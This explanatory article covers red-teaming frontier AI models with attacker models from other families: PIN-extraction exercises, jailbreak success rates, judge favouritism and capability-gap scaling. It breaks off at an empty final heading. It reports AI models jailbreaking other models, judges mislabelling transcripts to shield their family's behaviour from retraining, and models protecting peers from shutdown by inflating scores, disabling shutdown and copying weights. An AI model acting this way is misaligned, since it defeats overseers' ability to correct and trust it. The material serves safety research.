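# Using models from a different family as adversaries against frontier models

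## Attackers, targets, model families and kinds of access

Red teaming an AI model means attacking it on purpose to find out where it fails. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a systematic attempt to make a model act against its developer's goal or policy. People used to do most of this work by hand. Red teams now often use another AI model to search for failures, and some choose one that a different developer built from a different starting point. They hope this attacker will find failures that a close relative of the target would miss, though whether it does depends partly on which models count as relatives.

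Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI built a harmless version of the exercise in *IH-Challenge*. An assistant receives a system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions and outranks anything a user types. The message contains a made-up PIN and an order never to reveal it. A second model writes the user's side of the conversation and tries to get the PIN out. This attacking model is given the system message and its own goal, and proposes a user message. A tool adds the message to the conversation, collects the assistant's reply and runs a short Python program to check whether the reply broke the rule. The attacking model receives the verdict, some diagnostics and sometimes the reply itself, then revises its message. It repeats this until it stops or uses up its fixed number of tool calls, and its last message is taken as the attack.

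Every automated exercise has the same four parts. The attacker is the model, or the agent built on a model, that searches for inputs that make another model fail. The target, also called the "defender" or "victim" in papers, is the model or system under attack. The judge, which may be a person, a program or a third model, decides whether an attempt succeeded. The harness is the software that runs the attacker and target, enforces the rules and records the results. In the PIN case, the harness confines the attacker to the user's message, because an attacker that could rewrite the system message would succeed immediately without proving anything.

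Guo and colleagues used only tasks that a program can grade, because using a model as the judge encourages reward hacking, or raising the measured score without doing the task it was meant to measure. Checking whether a reply contains a PIN takes little judgement, but most harms are harder to recognise, and judges make mistakes about them.

The target may be a model (the trained network), a product (an application built on it) or a system (the product together with its monitoring, staff and users). Wang and colleagues draw this distinction and advise testing safeguards both separately and together, because a strong safeguard can mask a weakness in another. An attack on a chatbot may fail only because a filter blocked it, in which case the failure is weak evidence about the underlying model.

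*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, established the usual form of model-against-model testing. One language model wrote half a million questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive replies. About 3.7% of the questions (18,444) received an offensive reply. The attacker, target and classifier were all versions of DeepMind's Gopher model, so this early test involved only one model family.

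### What counts as one family

Developers first pretrain a language model by having it predict enormous amounts of text. This sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and produces a base model. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights using much less data, for example to produce a chat assistant or a model that resists a certain attack. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again.

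A model family is a set of models that descend from the same pretrained base or come from the same developer's training pipeline. A cross-family attacker belongs to a different family from its target. Definitions of a family vary. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) defines it as "a set of models sharing a pretrained ancestor", without reference to the developer. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) applies the same idea to a single checkpoint of Alibaba's Qwen and counts 143 models in its family. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) also treats a model as derived only if it reuses another model's weights, not just its architecture or code. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) instead groups models into families by training dataset.

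Researchers at Meta and UC Berkeley fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model whose weights Meta publishes, to ignore instructions hidden in the documents and web pages it reads. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack success rate on InjecAgent, a benchmark of hidden instructions, fell from 53.8% to 0.5%. Despite this change in behaviour, the fine-tuned model is still a Llama model because its training started from Llama's weights, so a Llama model attacking it is a same-family attacker. Chen and colleagues also applied their recipe to two Qwen models, which remain in the Qwen family. Because the Qwen and Llama versions share a defence, an attack aimed at that defence might work on both.

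Ancestry is less useful for identifying families when a developer publishes the weights of one model and sells only access to another, as Google does with Gemma and Gemini, because outsiders generally cannot check whether the two share a base. They can reasonably guess that the models share data, tooling and safety training methods, which is why a common pipeline can also count as a family tie. This tie is looser than inherited weights, and a red team that relies on it is inferring the relationship from the developer's name.

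Distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, complicates descent further. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used its R1 reasoning model to train students that had started as Qwen and Llama models. They are still Qwen and Llama models by descent, and their predictions reflect it. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared five of these students with 33 candidate relatives each, using the words each model ranked most likely to come next. The true base was the closest match for one student and the second closest for the other four, behind another relative of the base.

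Researchers disagree about how much a student model absorbs from its teacher beyond the content of the teacher's outputs. In "subliminal learning", a student picks up a trait of its teacher, such as a fondness for cats, from unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between an OLMo and a Qwen chat model for any of three animals. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), which uses base models, reports that teacher and student need not share initial weights, training data, size or architecture for a trait to transfer. The set-ups differ enough that both results may be right. Either way, a distilled model is linked to its teacher as well as to the model it was fine-tuned from. If a DeepSeek model attacks one of the Qwen students, the two are from different families by descent,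 but the attacker's developer also made the target's teacher.

The remaining base models share no ancestor but learned from much the same text. Wu and colleagues provide the most useful numbers on these. They gave 32 open-weight models 250 short prompts and took the 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that each model ranked highest near its final layer. For each pair of models, they divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on either list. Their corrected score subtracts the overlap that the same two models show on mismatched prompts, which reflects little besides common vocabulary.

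| How the two models are related | Corrected overlap | Raw overlap | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on identical data | 0.35 | 0.48 | 3 |
| A base model and a fine-tuned version of it | 0.33 | 0.39 | 3 |
| Two sizes from one lineage | 0.28 | 0.38 | 36 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.25 | 0.37 | 30 |
| No known connection | 0.17 | 0.22 | 418 |

The top row is less surprising because its three pairs are all Pythia models, which one organisation trained at different sizes on the same data with the same recipe, making them a family by pipeline. Other organisations' models trained on the same corpus, the Pile, give better evidence that models from different families can resemble each other. Measured on final outputs, Cerebras-GPT, which has a different developer, tokenizer and recipe, had a corrected overlap of 0.35 with Pythia. RWKV, which does not use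 the transformer architecture that the others use, reached 0.43. Both are different families from Pythia by the definition above, but their scores were more than twice the 0.15 for pairs with no documented relationship.

So family is a matter of degree, with no natural cut-off. The categories in the table overlap, and Wu and colleagues warn against using the averages to classify a single pair. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly notes that no fixed share of matching outputs proves descent, because fine-tuning can change a model a little or a lot. If both models' weights are open, a red team can at least test for shared ancestry. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test that detected all 69 related pairs among 21 models of the Llama 2 architecture, even where fine-tuning had used hundreds of billions of tokens.

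This evidence suggests that a red team should state the target's base model, developer, teacher model and, where known, training data, because the label "cross-family" can hide how closely the attacker and target are related. The evidence doesn't measure shared weaknesses, since two models can agree on the most likely next word and still break under quite different attacks.

### Whose weights are open

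Black-box access means being able only to send inputs to a model and read its outputs, as a customer of a commercial assistant can. White-box access means being able to read a model's weights and so to compute gradients, inspect its internal activity or fine-tune it. Some set-ups fall in between. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's automated attacker, which has no access to its targets' weights but often receives the probability that a target assigned to each token of its reply.

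An exercise may involve three models whose weights could be open, and what the red team can do depends on which of them are:

- With the attacker's own weights, the team can train the attacker to attack better, and the target need only answer queries. GPT-Red is an example. OpenAI started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained the attacker against a range of its own models, which also makes it a same-family case.
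- With the target's weights, the team can compute which changes to an input push the target towards failure. Chen and colleagues include a gradient attack of this sort in their tests of Meta-SecAlign.
- With a surrogate's weights, the team can do the same computation on a stand-in and send the result to a target whose weights are closed, hoping that it works there too.

Writers use "white-box attack" for more than one setup. An attacker may use white-box access to a surrogate model to compute an input, then send it to the real target through black-box access. A fine-tuned open-weight attacker can question a closed assistant without white-box access to the assistant. The term is informative only when the writer names the model whose weights were open.

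### Threat models and transfer

A threat model states what the attacker may know and change, what resources it may use, and what counts as success. In the PIN exercise, the attacker knows the system message, may write only the user's message, has a fixed number of tool calls, and succeeds if the reply breaks the rule. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) expresses this formally as a triple (s, D, C), where s is the true criterion of success, D is the distribution of goals from which the test cases come, and C covers the conditions, such as access and budget. The judge that the harness runs stands in for s, often imperfectly.

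Threat models for the same kind of attack can differ. Chen and colleagues let the attacker insert or alter text in untrusted data, and assume that the attacker knows the legitimate prompt and the template that formats it. GPT-Red is allowed to change a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, typically sees the user's latest message, and has a limited number of queries. An attack that breaks these rules earns no reward. Wang and colleagues want such limits to reflect real conditions. A provider can ban a customer who sends thousands of suspicious queries, so a realistic black-box attacker can make only a few queries. Someone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune the safeguards away, so a white-box threat model that forbids fine-tuning is unrealistic.

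An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model it was not developed against. Every surrogate attack depends on transfer, and model family affects it directly. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), drawing on earlier work, notes that adversarial prompts optimised on a pretrained model transfer better to its fine-tuned descendants than prompts optimised on unrelated models. Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine defenders and replayed the attacks it found for each one against the other eight, but successful attacks did not always transfer.

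### Two attack success rates

Red teams usually report an attack success rate (ASR), which has two meanings. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) defines it as the share of attempts that succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published rates are usually the share of goals met, where a goal (one test case) may count as met if any of many attempts succeeded.

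If a red team makes 90 attempts at each of 100 test cases and succeeds in 90 of the 9,000 attempts, its attack success rate (ASR) per attempt is 1%. If every attempt had the same independent 1% chance of success, a given case would survive all 90 with probability 0.99^90, or about 0.40, so the ASR per test case would be about 60%. In general, the chance of at least one success in K such attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance per attempt; *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this formula with the same figures. But real cases vary in difficulty. With the same 1% rate per attempt, the ASR per test case would be 1% if all 90 successes fell on one fragile case, and 90% if they fell on 90 different cases.

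This has made published comparisons misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one in which a new jailbreak (a way of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse) scored 0.89 and an older one 0.31. The new method's score used the best of 392 replies per request, while the older one's used a single reply. They also found that asking Llama 2 7B each plain request 50 times, with the randomness of its replies set high, succeeded on 83% of the requests. Nguyen and colleagues found that a ranking reversed when they changed the number of replies allowed and the number of separate searches. On the open-weight model Vicuna, a method that rewrites the request went from 32 percentage points ahead of a method that wraps it in fiction to 50 points behind.

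Wallace and colleagues use both forms of ASR in one paper. Their chart of how attacks improve with more queries shows the share of test cases with at least one success. Their figure of under 4% for GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red is an average across attempts, so the share of test cases in which a persistent attacker would eventually succeed could be considerably higher.

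## The reasons for choosing an attacker from another family

An attack success rate describes one attacker against one target, so a red team's choice of attacker affects what it finds. Five claims support choosing an attacker from outside the target's family:

1. A relative of the target may share its weaknesses and overlook them.
2. Many closed models refuse to do attack work, while open-weight models refuse less and a red team can modify them.
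3. A model may be lenient towards its own kind.
4. Real attackers use whatever model serves them.
5. A developer that tests its product with its own model is not independent.

Only the claims about shared weaknesses and leniency specifically support choosing an attacker from another family. The claim about refusal supports using open-weight models, the one about real attackers supports using several models, and the one about independence supports involving another organisation.

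### Shared weaknesses

Training teaches a model which requests look dangerous, but leaves gaps in that knowledge. An attacker trained on the same data and with the same safety methods as its target may have the same gaps. It might then never propose the inputs that the target handles badly, and the target would look safer than it is.

But an attacker could also benefit from being in the same family as the target. If the two models share a weakness, an input that works against the attacker will probably work against the target too, so the red team can test inputs on the attacker first. A same-family attacker might therefore find fewer kinds of failure but find them sooner. Only measurements can show which effect is larger, and they have to control for general ability, because a model from another family is usually also stronger or weaker than the target.

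### Refusal

An attacker has to write manipulative or harmful-looking messages, and safety training teaches models to decline that kind of work. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) reports that most capable closed models refuse to run jailbreaking experiments. Earlier researchers therefore used open-weight models that did not refuse, or private models without refusal training.

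The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, in 2026. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that it could not finish one benchmark.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a larger test that the data company Scale AI ran in September 2026. The company gave six models 1,849 cyber misuse prompts, each a single message written by a person. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and used 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A judge model counted a reply as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The most permissive model, an open-weight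 model, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

Neither test asked a model to red-team another model. Helping with a cyberattack and helping to test a chatbot's safeguards are different requests, and a model may refuse one and accept the other. Some of the violations in Scale's figure may also come from models that the adversarial tactics fooled, rather than from models that were willing to help. The 44% is for one release, so it doesn't show that open-weight models in general are permissive.

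Open weights are useful even when a model refuses requests, because a red team can fine-tune the refusals away. The team can also run the model without a commercial provider, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes, so nobody else can withdraw or change it partway through a series of tests.

However, closed models that refuse to attack other models can sometimes be jailbroken into doing so. Kritz and colleagues at Scale AI did this with refusal-trained models and called the results J2 attackers, short for "jailbreaking to jailbreak". They tested them on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an attack success rate of 97.5% against GPT-4o, about as high as expert human red teamers. The best attacker against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most robust targets, was OpenAI's o3, with 60.5%. These rates are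 per request, and an attacker could try each request repeatedly. In an earlier version of the work, which Scale AI summarises on its website, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 93% and 91% against GPT-4o.

J2 attackers could also jailbreak copies of themselves, and this worked much better with newer models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 than with the older GPT-4o. So a red team doesn't have to look outside the target's family because of refusal training. But refusal training makes closed attackers less dependable, since J2 attackers sometimes started refusing again partway through.

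A developer can avoid refusals more easily by using a version of its own model trained to be helpful but not to refuse. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) used such a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 4 to probe OpenAI's models. Refusal is therefore a reason to choose another family mainly for outside red teams, which usually get closed models only in their public form.

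Outside teams that use open-weight models may have to accept a weaker attacker. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found GLM-5.2 the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of testing. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also likened its cyber ability to that of Opus 4.6, and rated its overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model showed comparable technical depth on bounded tasks but was less reliable, and that it solved none of a set of open-ended research tasks.

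Some of the difference may come from the software around the model. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by Graphistry in which GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, while Claude Opus solved 35 inside Graphistry's own harness. All of these results concern attacks on computer systems, and the models may rank differently at getting past another model's safeguards.

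The next version of GLM was stronger, but Z.ai released it more cautiously. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known security flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls and gave access only to selected security partners. If other open-weight developers do the same as their models improve, red teams can't count on getting new attackers that are both capable and permissive.

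### Leniency towards relatives

Most of the evidence on leniency comes from models that judge other models' work, not from models that attack. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) choose between pairs of answers written by models from different families. They collected 9,312 judgments, and no model judged its own answers.

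The obvious way to measure favouritism is to compare how a judge treats its own family with how it treats the others. This is misleading, because a family that writes better answers gets more support from every judge, including its relatives. By this measure the Qwen judge looked heavily biased and the Yi judge looked fair, mostly because Qwen's answers were better. Awuni and colleagues instead kept the family of the answer fixed and compared the judges:

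lift(f) = P(f, f) − the average of P(j, f) over the other three judges j

Here P(j, f) is the average support that a judge from family j gave answers from family f. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% support and the other three judges gave them 42.1%, a lift of 7.6 percentage points. All four families had a positive lift, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and the overall lift was 6.7 points.

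Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. Answers from a judge's own model family were about twice as predictable to it, token by token, as other answers, and the effect shrank by 61% once the researchers adjusted for predictability. The judges' choices were also unstable, as swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, which the researchers counted as ties.

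Other studies report less consistent favouritism. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges give higher scores to their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges do not. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, reports favouritism in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models. *UDA* (2025) reports that some judges overrate their own answers by up to 90% and others underrate theirs by up to 38%. A red team can't tell from a model's family alone whether it will favour related models, or by how much.

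Preferring answers from a model in the same family is also different from excusing that model's failures. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether judges excuse failures in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction to help with either experiments meant to distress AI models or mass surveillance. The judges had to decide whether the model had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no. They also told each judge that its own developer would use correctly labelled transcripts to train this behaviour out of future models.

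Five Claude judges gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of their calls, compared with 1% to 14% for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. With a prompt saying that the wrong label would be the one used against the behaviour, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% on the same transcripts. Stricter instructions also cut the Claude judges' error rates, to between 6.7% and 23.3%, though several then often declined to give a label.

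This may reflect shared values rather than favouritism toward a related model. Every transcript showed a Claude model refusing on ethical grounds that Claude judges may be especially ready to defend, and Lynch and colleagues did not search equally for behaviour that other developers' models would defend. A GPT judge might do the same for behaviour that OpenAI trained it to approve. Either way, a red team faces a similar problem, because models from one developer tend to learn the same values, and a same-family judge may not report conduct that a judge from another family would.

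Models also sometimes protect other models from being shut down. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes experiments at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which one model had to assess another or manage its files, and doing the job faithfully would lead to the other's shutdown. All seven models tested protected their peers at significant rates. Some inflated a peer's scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the peer's weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the peer.

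Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) uses the term "peer-preservation" for models protecting each other. Kahn's results vary with the history between the two models, though even peers with a hostile history received some protection. He reports no comparison by family. If models protect each other regardless of family, choosing an attacker from another family won't solve the problem.

A red team can reduce the risk by not telling a model the consequences of its verdict. This is only a partial remedy, because Claude Mythos Preview still mislabelled 27.8% of calls when Lynch and colleagues removed the sentence about consequences.

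None of this work measures leniency in red teaming itself. To do that, researchers would have to compare equally able attackers against the same target, much as Awuni and colleagues kept the family of the answer fixed, and see whether attackers from the target's family give up sooner or miss more. The little evidence from actual attacks gives no sign of leniency. J2 attackers succeeded against copies of themselves. When Kritz and colleagues had J2 attackers grade their own attempts, the attackers overcounted their successes, which would make a target look weaker than it is.

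The evidence is about judging, so it supports using an outside judge more than an outside attacker. A red team can easily add an outside judge. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes using GPT-5 to grade a sample of 250 prompts as a check on the Claude graders. GPT-5 and the Claude graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. A manual review found that they were measuring even-handedness differently, so disagreement between judges from different families is not by itself evidence of favouritism.

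### The models that real attackers use

A red team tries to find failures before real attackers do, and those attackers can use any model they can get. Oathout and colleagues argue that when a closed model refuses, an attacker will turn to a more permissive one. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately also has no provider to watch for misuse or close the account.

Real attackers do not always choose open weights, though. Oathout and colleagues also cite Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool, a closed commercial product, to attack roughly thirty organisations. The AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. The victims included financial institutions and government agencies, so the case is only indirect evidence about which model someone would use to jailbreak a chatbot.

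This is a reason to test with several attackers. Someone trying to break Claude might use GLM, GPT or Claude itself, and the J2 results suggest that using Claude would be practical. A red team that replaced its same-family attacker with one model from another family would still test only one of these attackers.

An attacker from another family may also be more closely related to its target than it appears. Axios reported that Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The claim is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If it is true, GLM-5.2 has the same kind of relationship to GPT and Claude as DeepSeek's distilled models have to R1.

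### Independence from the developer

A developer that tests its own model has a commercial interest in the result, and can also bias it unintentionally through its choice of attacker, prompts and judge. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic addressed this by testing each other's public models, and they published their findings in August.

In Anthropic's tests of OpenAI models, Bowman and colleagues had the helpful-only Claude Opus 4 hold long simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, starting from 250 seed prompts. In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 chose its own lines of attack and investigated each target 50 times. Claude models also scored the results, in nearly all cases without information about which model they were scoring. Anthropic ran the same tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison.

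In its parallel report, OpenAI (2025) mostly used prepared tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one, OpenAI took prompts that human red teamers had found by working on particular OpenAI models and gave them unchanged to the other models. In another, it asked each model 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations and scored the replies with an automatic grader.

Both companies worked through public developer interfaces, and each relaxed some of the safety filters outside its models so that the tests could run. Anthropic could not read the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it left out tests that depended on it. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning and quoted it in its report.

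Each company described biases in its own method, and these did not all favour its own models:

- Anthropic had built its conversation software for Claude, and it presented tools to OpenAI's models in an unfamiliar text format. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts.
- Anthropic had designed a separate set of fictional scenarios around Claude's known problems, so they could easily miss problems specific to OpenAI's models.
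- OpenAI had collected its replayed prompts by attacking its own models, so it expected Claude to do well on them, and Claude did.
- OpenAI's automatic grader often marked nuanced refusals as failures, and it did so more often for Claude. After reading many of the replies, OpenAI attributed most of Claude's apparent disadvantage against o3 and o4-mini on that test to grader errors.

Both companies warned against precise comparisons because each knew its own models better, but the broad findings showed no sign of simple favouritism. In Anthropic's tests, which used Claude as attacker and judge, o3 scored as well as Anthropic's own models or better on alignment, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to assist with misuse than Anthropic expected. OpenAI said that these findings generally matched its existing research priorities, so the outside testing confirmed known problems more than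 it revealed new ones. Some tests did cover subjects OpenAI had not prioritised, such as whistleblowing.

The exercise changed the testers as well as the attacking model, so it can't show how much the attacker's family contributed. Independence depends mainly on who runs the test. If Anthropic's staff used a GPT model to attack Claude, they would still decide what goals to set, when to stop and what to publish. An outside model can help with a narrower problem that honest staff may not notice. For example, some of Lynch and colleagues' Claude judges assessed whether a model followed Anthropic's guidelines instead of whether it obeyed its operator.

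Human review may help more. In an Anthropic experiment, an audit with a human in the loop distinguished three models that would sabotage their users' work from two benign ones. Anthropic's automated auditing agent alone identified only one of the three, even though none of them tried to hide.

### The case for a same-family attacker

A developer knows how it trained its model, which tools the model expects and how the model has failed before. Lacking this knowledge can cause problems such as the tool-use errors in Anthropic's tests. A developer can also give its attacker information that outsiders rarely get, such as the token probabilities that GPT-Red often receives.

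A developer also has more control over the attacker when it uses its own model. The developer can remove the attacker's refusals, train it further, keep the same version throughout the tests and read its full reasoning. An outside team can do much of this with an open-weight model, but not with a closed one.

Confidentiality matters most before a release. The target may be secret, and a list of attacks that work on it would help criminals and competitors. Scale kept its J2 prompts private for a similar reason. With an in-house attacker, neither the target's replies nor the successful attacks need to leave the company.

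### The costs of an outside attacker

A red team can use an outside attacker through another developer's interface or download its weights. Using the interface sends data to that developer, which may be a competitor. The data includes the target's replies, which the attacker needs to adapt its attacks, and may include confidential system messages. The developer could store this data or close the account partway through testing.

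The provider's terms of service may also forbid the work. Requests to write jailbreaks look like misuse, and a provider may restrict the use of its model's outputs to train other models, which would be a problem for a developer that wants to train its target on the attacks it finds. OpenAI and Anthropic could agree on exceptions because they were cooperating, but Bowman and colleagues say such coordination takes substantial logistical effort, and they expect it to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing.

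Downloading the weights keeps the data in-house but requires the red team to run a model that it has little reason to trust. The model's developer could have trained it to behave harmfully when a rare trigger appears, or someone could have altered the copy before the red team downloaded it. Comparing the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the published one can reveal an altered copy but can't show that the original is safe. The danger is greater when the attacker is an agent that can run code and reach an unreleased target, so the red team should keep it off the internet and away from passwords and other systems.

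These drawbacks are greatest for a developer testing an unreleased model, because it has the most to lose from a leak and can already build an attacker that doesn't refuse from its own models. An outside team testing a public product has fewer secrets to protect, and the closed models it can get usually still refuse harmful requests. Its most practical choice is often an open-weight attacker run on isolated machines, whichever family the target belongs to.

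## Whether family matters once capability is taken into account

A raw comparison of attackers from different families reveals little about the effect of family, because the attackers usually differ in ability too. Ability varies widely even within a family, and in one large experiment the seven Qwen2.5 models scored between 15% and 62% on the same multiple-choice exam. If the highest-scoring one beats a small Llama model at attacking a Llama target, the reason could be its greater ability, its different training or both.

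### The capability gap

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured how much capability matters. The study used 22 open-weight models as attackers and 29 models as targets, which gave more than 600 pairs. The attackers came from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 groups. The targets were the same 22 models in their original form, plus closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

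The researchers first fine-tuned the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples to stop them from refusing, since refusals would have made some capable attackers look weak. This changed each model's score on the MMLU-Pro exam by at most four percentage points. The attackers used four published methods. In PAIR and TAP, the attacker keeps rewriting a message in response to feedback. PAP draws on a list of persuasion strategies, and Crescendo escalates gradually over a conversation. An attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked. For each attacker-target pair, the researchers kept the ASR of the best method.

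They defined the capability gap as the difference between the two models' MMLU-Pro scores on a logit scale:

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A positive gap means that the attacker is the more capable model. The logit scale stretches differences near the top, so a rise from 89% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 20% to 30%. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues then fitted a straight line:

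logit(ASR) = k × δ + b

Here k is the rate at which success changes with the gap, and b sets the success rate of an attacker that is exactly as capable as the target. Converted back into percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve. The median line across targets had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, leaving out Llama 2 and the smaller of the original Llama 3 models because the line fitted them poorly. For an attacker that scores 62%, like the strongest in the experiment, it gives these predictions:

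| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap | Predicted ASR per request |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.90 | 68% |
| 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | −0.90 | 9% |
| 90% | −1.71 | 2% |

The measured results had the same general shape. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. The highest success rate against a target fell gradually as the target's score approached 62%, then dropped rapidly once the target was more capable than every attacker. When the target was far ahead, with a gap below −3.5, no attacker's success rate exceeded 20%. A repeat with PAIR on a second set of harmful requests produced higher success rates but the same trends.

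The predicted percentages are less reliable than the direction of the trend. An intercept of −0.79 is lower than 22 of the 23 intercepts the paper lists for individual targets, excluding the four poorly fitting Llama models. The median of those 23 is 1.23, which would give a prediction of 77% for an evenly matched attacker instead of 31%.

Targets also differ widely in robustness at the same capability gap. Against an evenly matched attacker, the individual fits predict an ASR of under 2% for Llama 2 7B and 95% for Qwen2.5 32B. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the early Llama models were unusually robust because of their safety training, which made Llama 2 prone to refusing even harmless requests. Later Llama models returned to the general trend.

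The relation was also weaker for the targets most like current frontier models. The slopes for o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro were between 0.92 and 1.18, well below the median, so success against them fell less steeply as the gap grew. The gap also explained less of the variation in the results for these targets. All the attackers were weaker than these targets, so there was data for only part of the curve. These results come from 2025 models, and the 2026 experiments described below are too small, or too different in design, to confirm them for newer ones.

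Panfilov and colleagues did not include a term for family in their model, although their data could support one. The 22 open models form 484 possible pairings, of which 120 fall within one of the five families. That count depends on how family is defined, because Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2 and so belongs with Llama by descent. On average, the capability gap explained about 64% of the variation in a target's results on the logit scale, so family could explain some of the rest.

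One of their results is weak evidence that any such effect is small. The curve fitted to Qwen2.5 targets, some of whose attackers were also Qwen2.5 models, closely matched the results for closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. None of the attackers came from those companies' model families. If attackers had a large advantage against targets from their own family, the Qwen curve should have overestimated their success against the closed models. The evidence is weak because differences in safety training between the Qwen and closed models could have cancelled out a family effect.

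### Attacking skill that a benchmark misses

MMLU-Pro measures knowledge and reasoning, which are only part of what an attacker needs. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlated most strongly with scores on MMLU-Pro's social science sections, such as psychology, and less with scores on science and engineering. They suggest that good attackers may rely on persuasion, though the correlation doesn't establish this.

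*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) includes an example of a capable model that attacked badly. The researchers instructed four reasoning models to jailbreak nine targets in ten-turn conversations, with 70 harmful requests as goals. Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. DeepSeek-R1 reached the maximum score on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71%. Qwen3 235B reached it on only 13%.

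Qwen3 235B often revealed its tactics to the target, despite an instruction not to. It also confused its role and sometimes tried to prevent the jailbreak. An exam-style benchmark would not detect either problem. Hagendorff and colleagues had not removed the attackers' refusals, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew on ethical grounds after it recognised that a jailbreak had succeeded. A red team comparing the two models might therefore attribute a difference to family when it came from role confusion and refusals.

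Training can also make an attacker much better than its general ability would suggest. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes attackers with only a billion parameters that were trained for the task and broke much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their relation may not capture such attackers, but note that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones. Similarly, Wallace and colleagues' attacks did not always transfer between defenders.

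### Experiments that cross families

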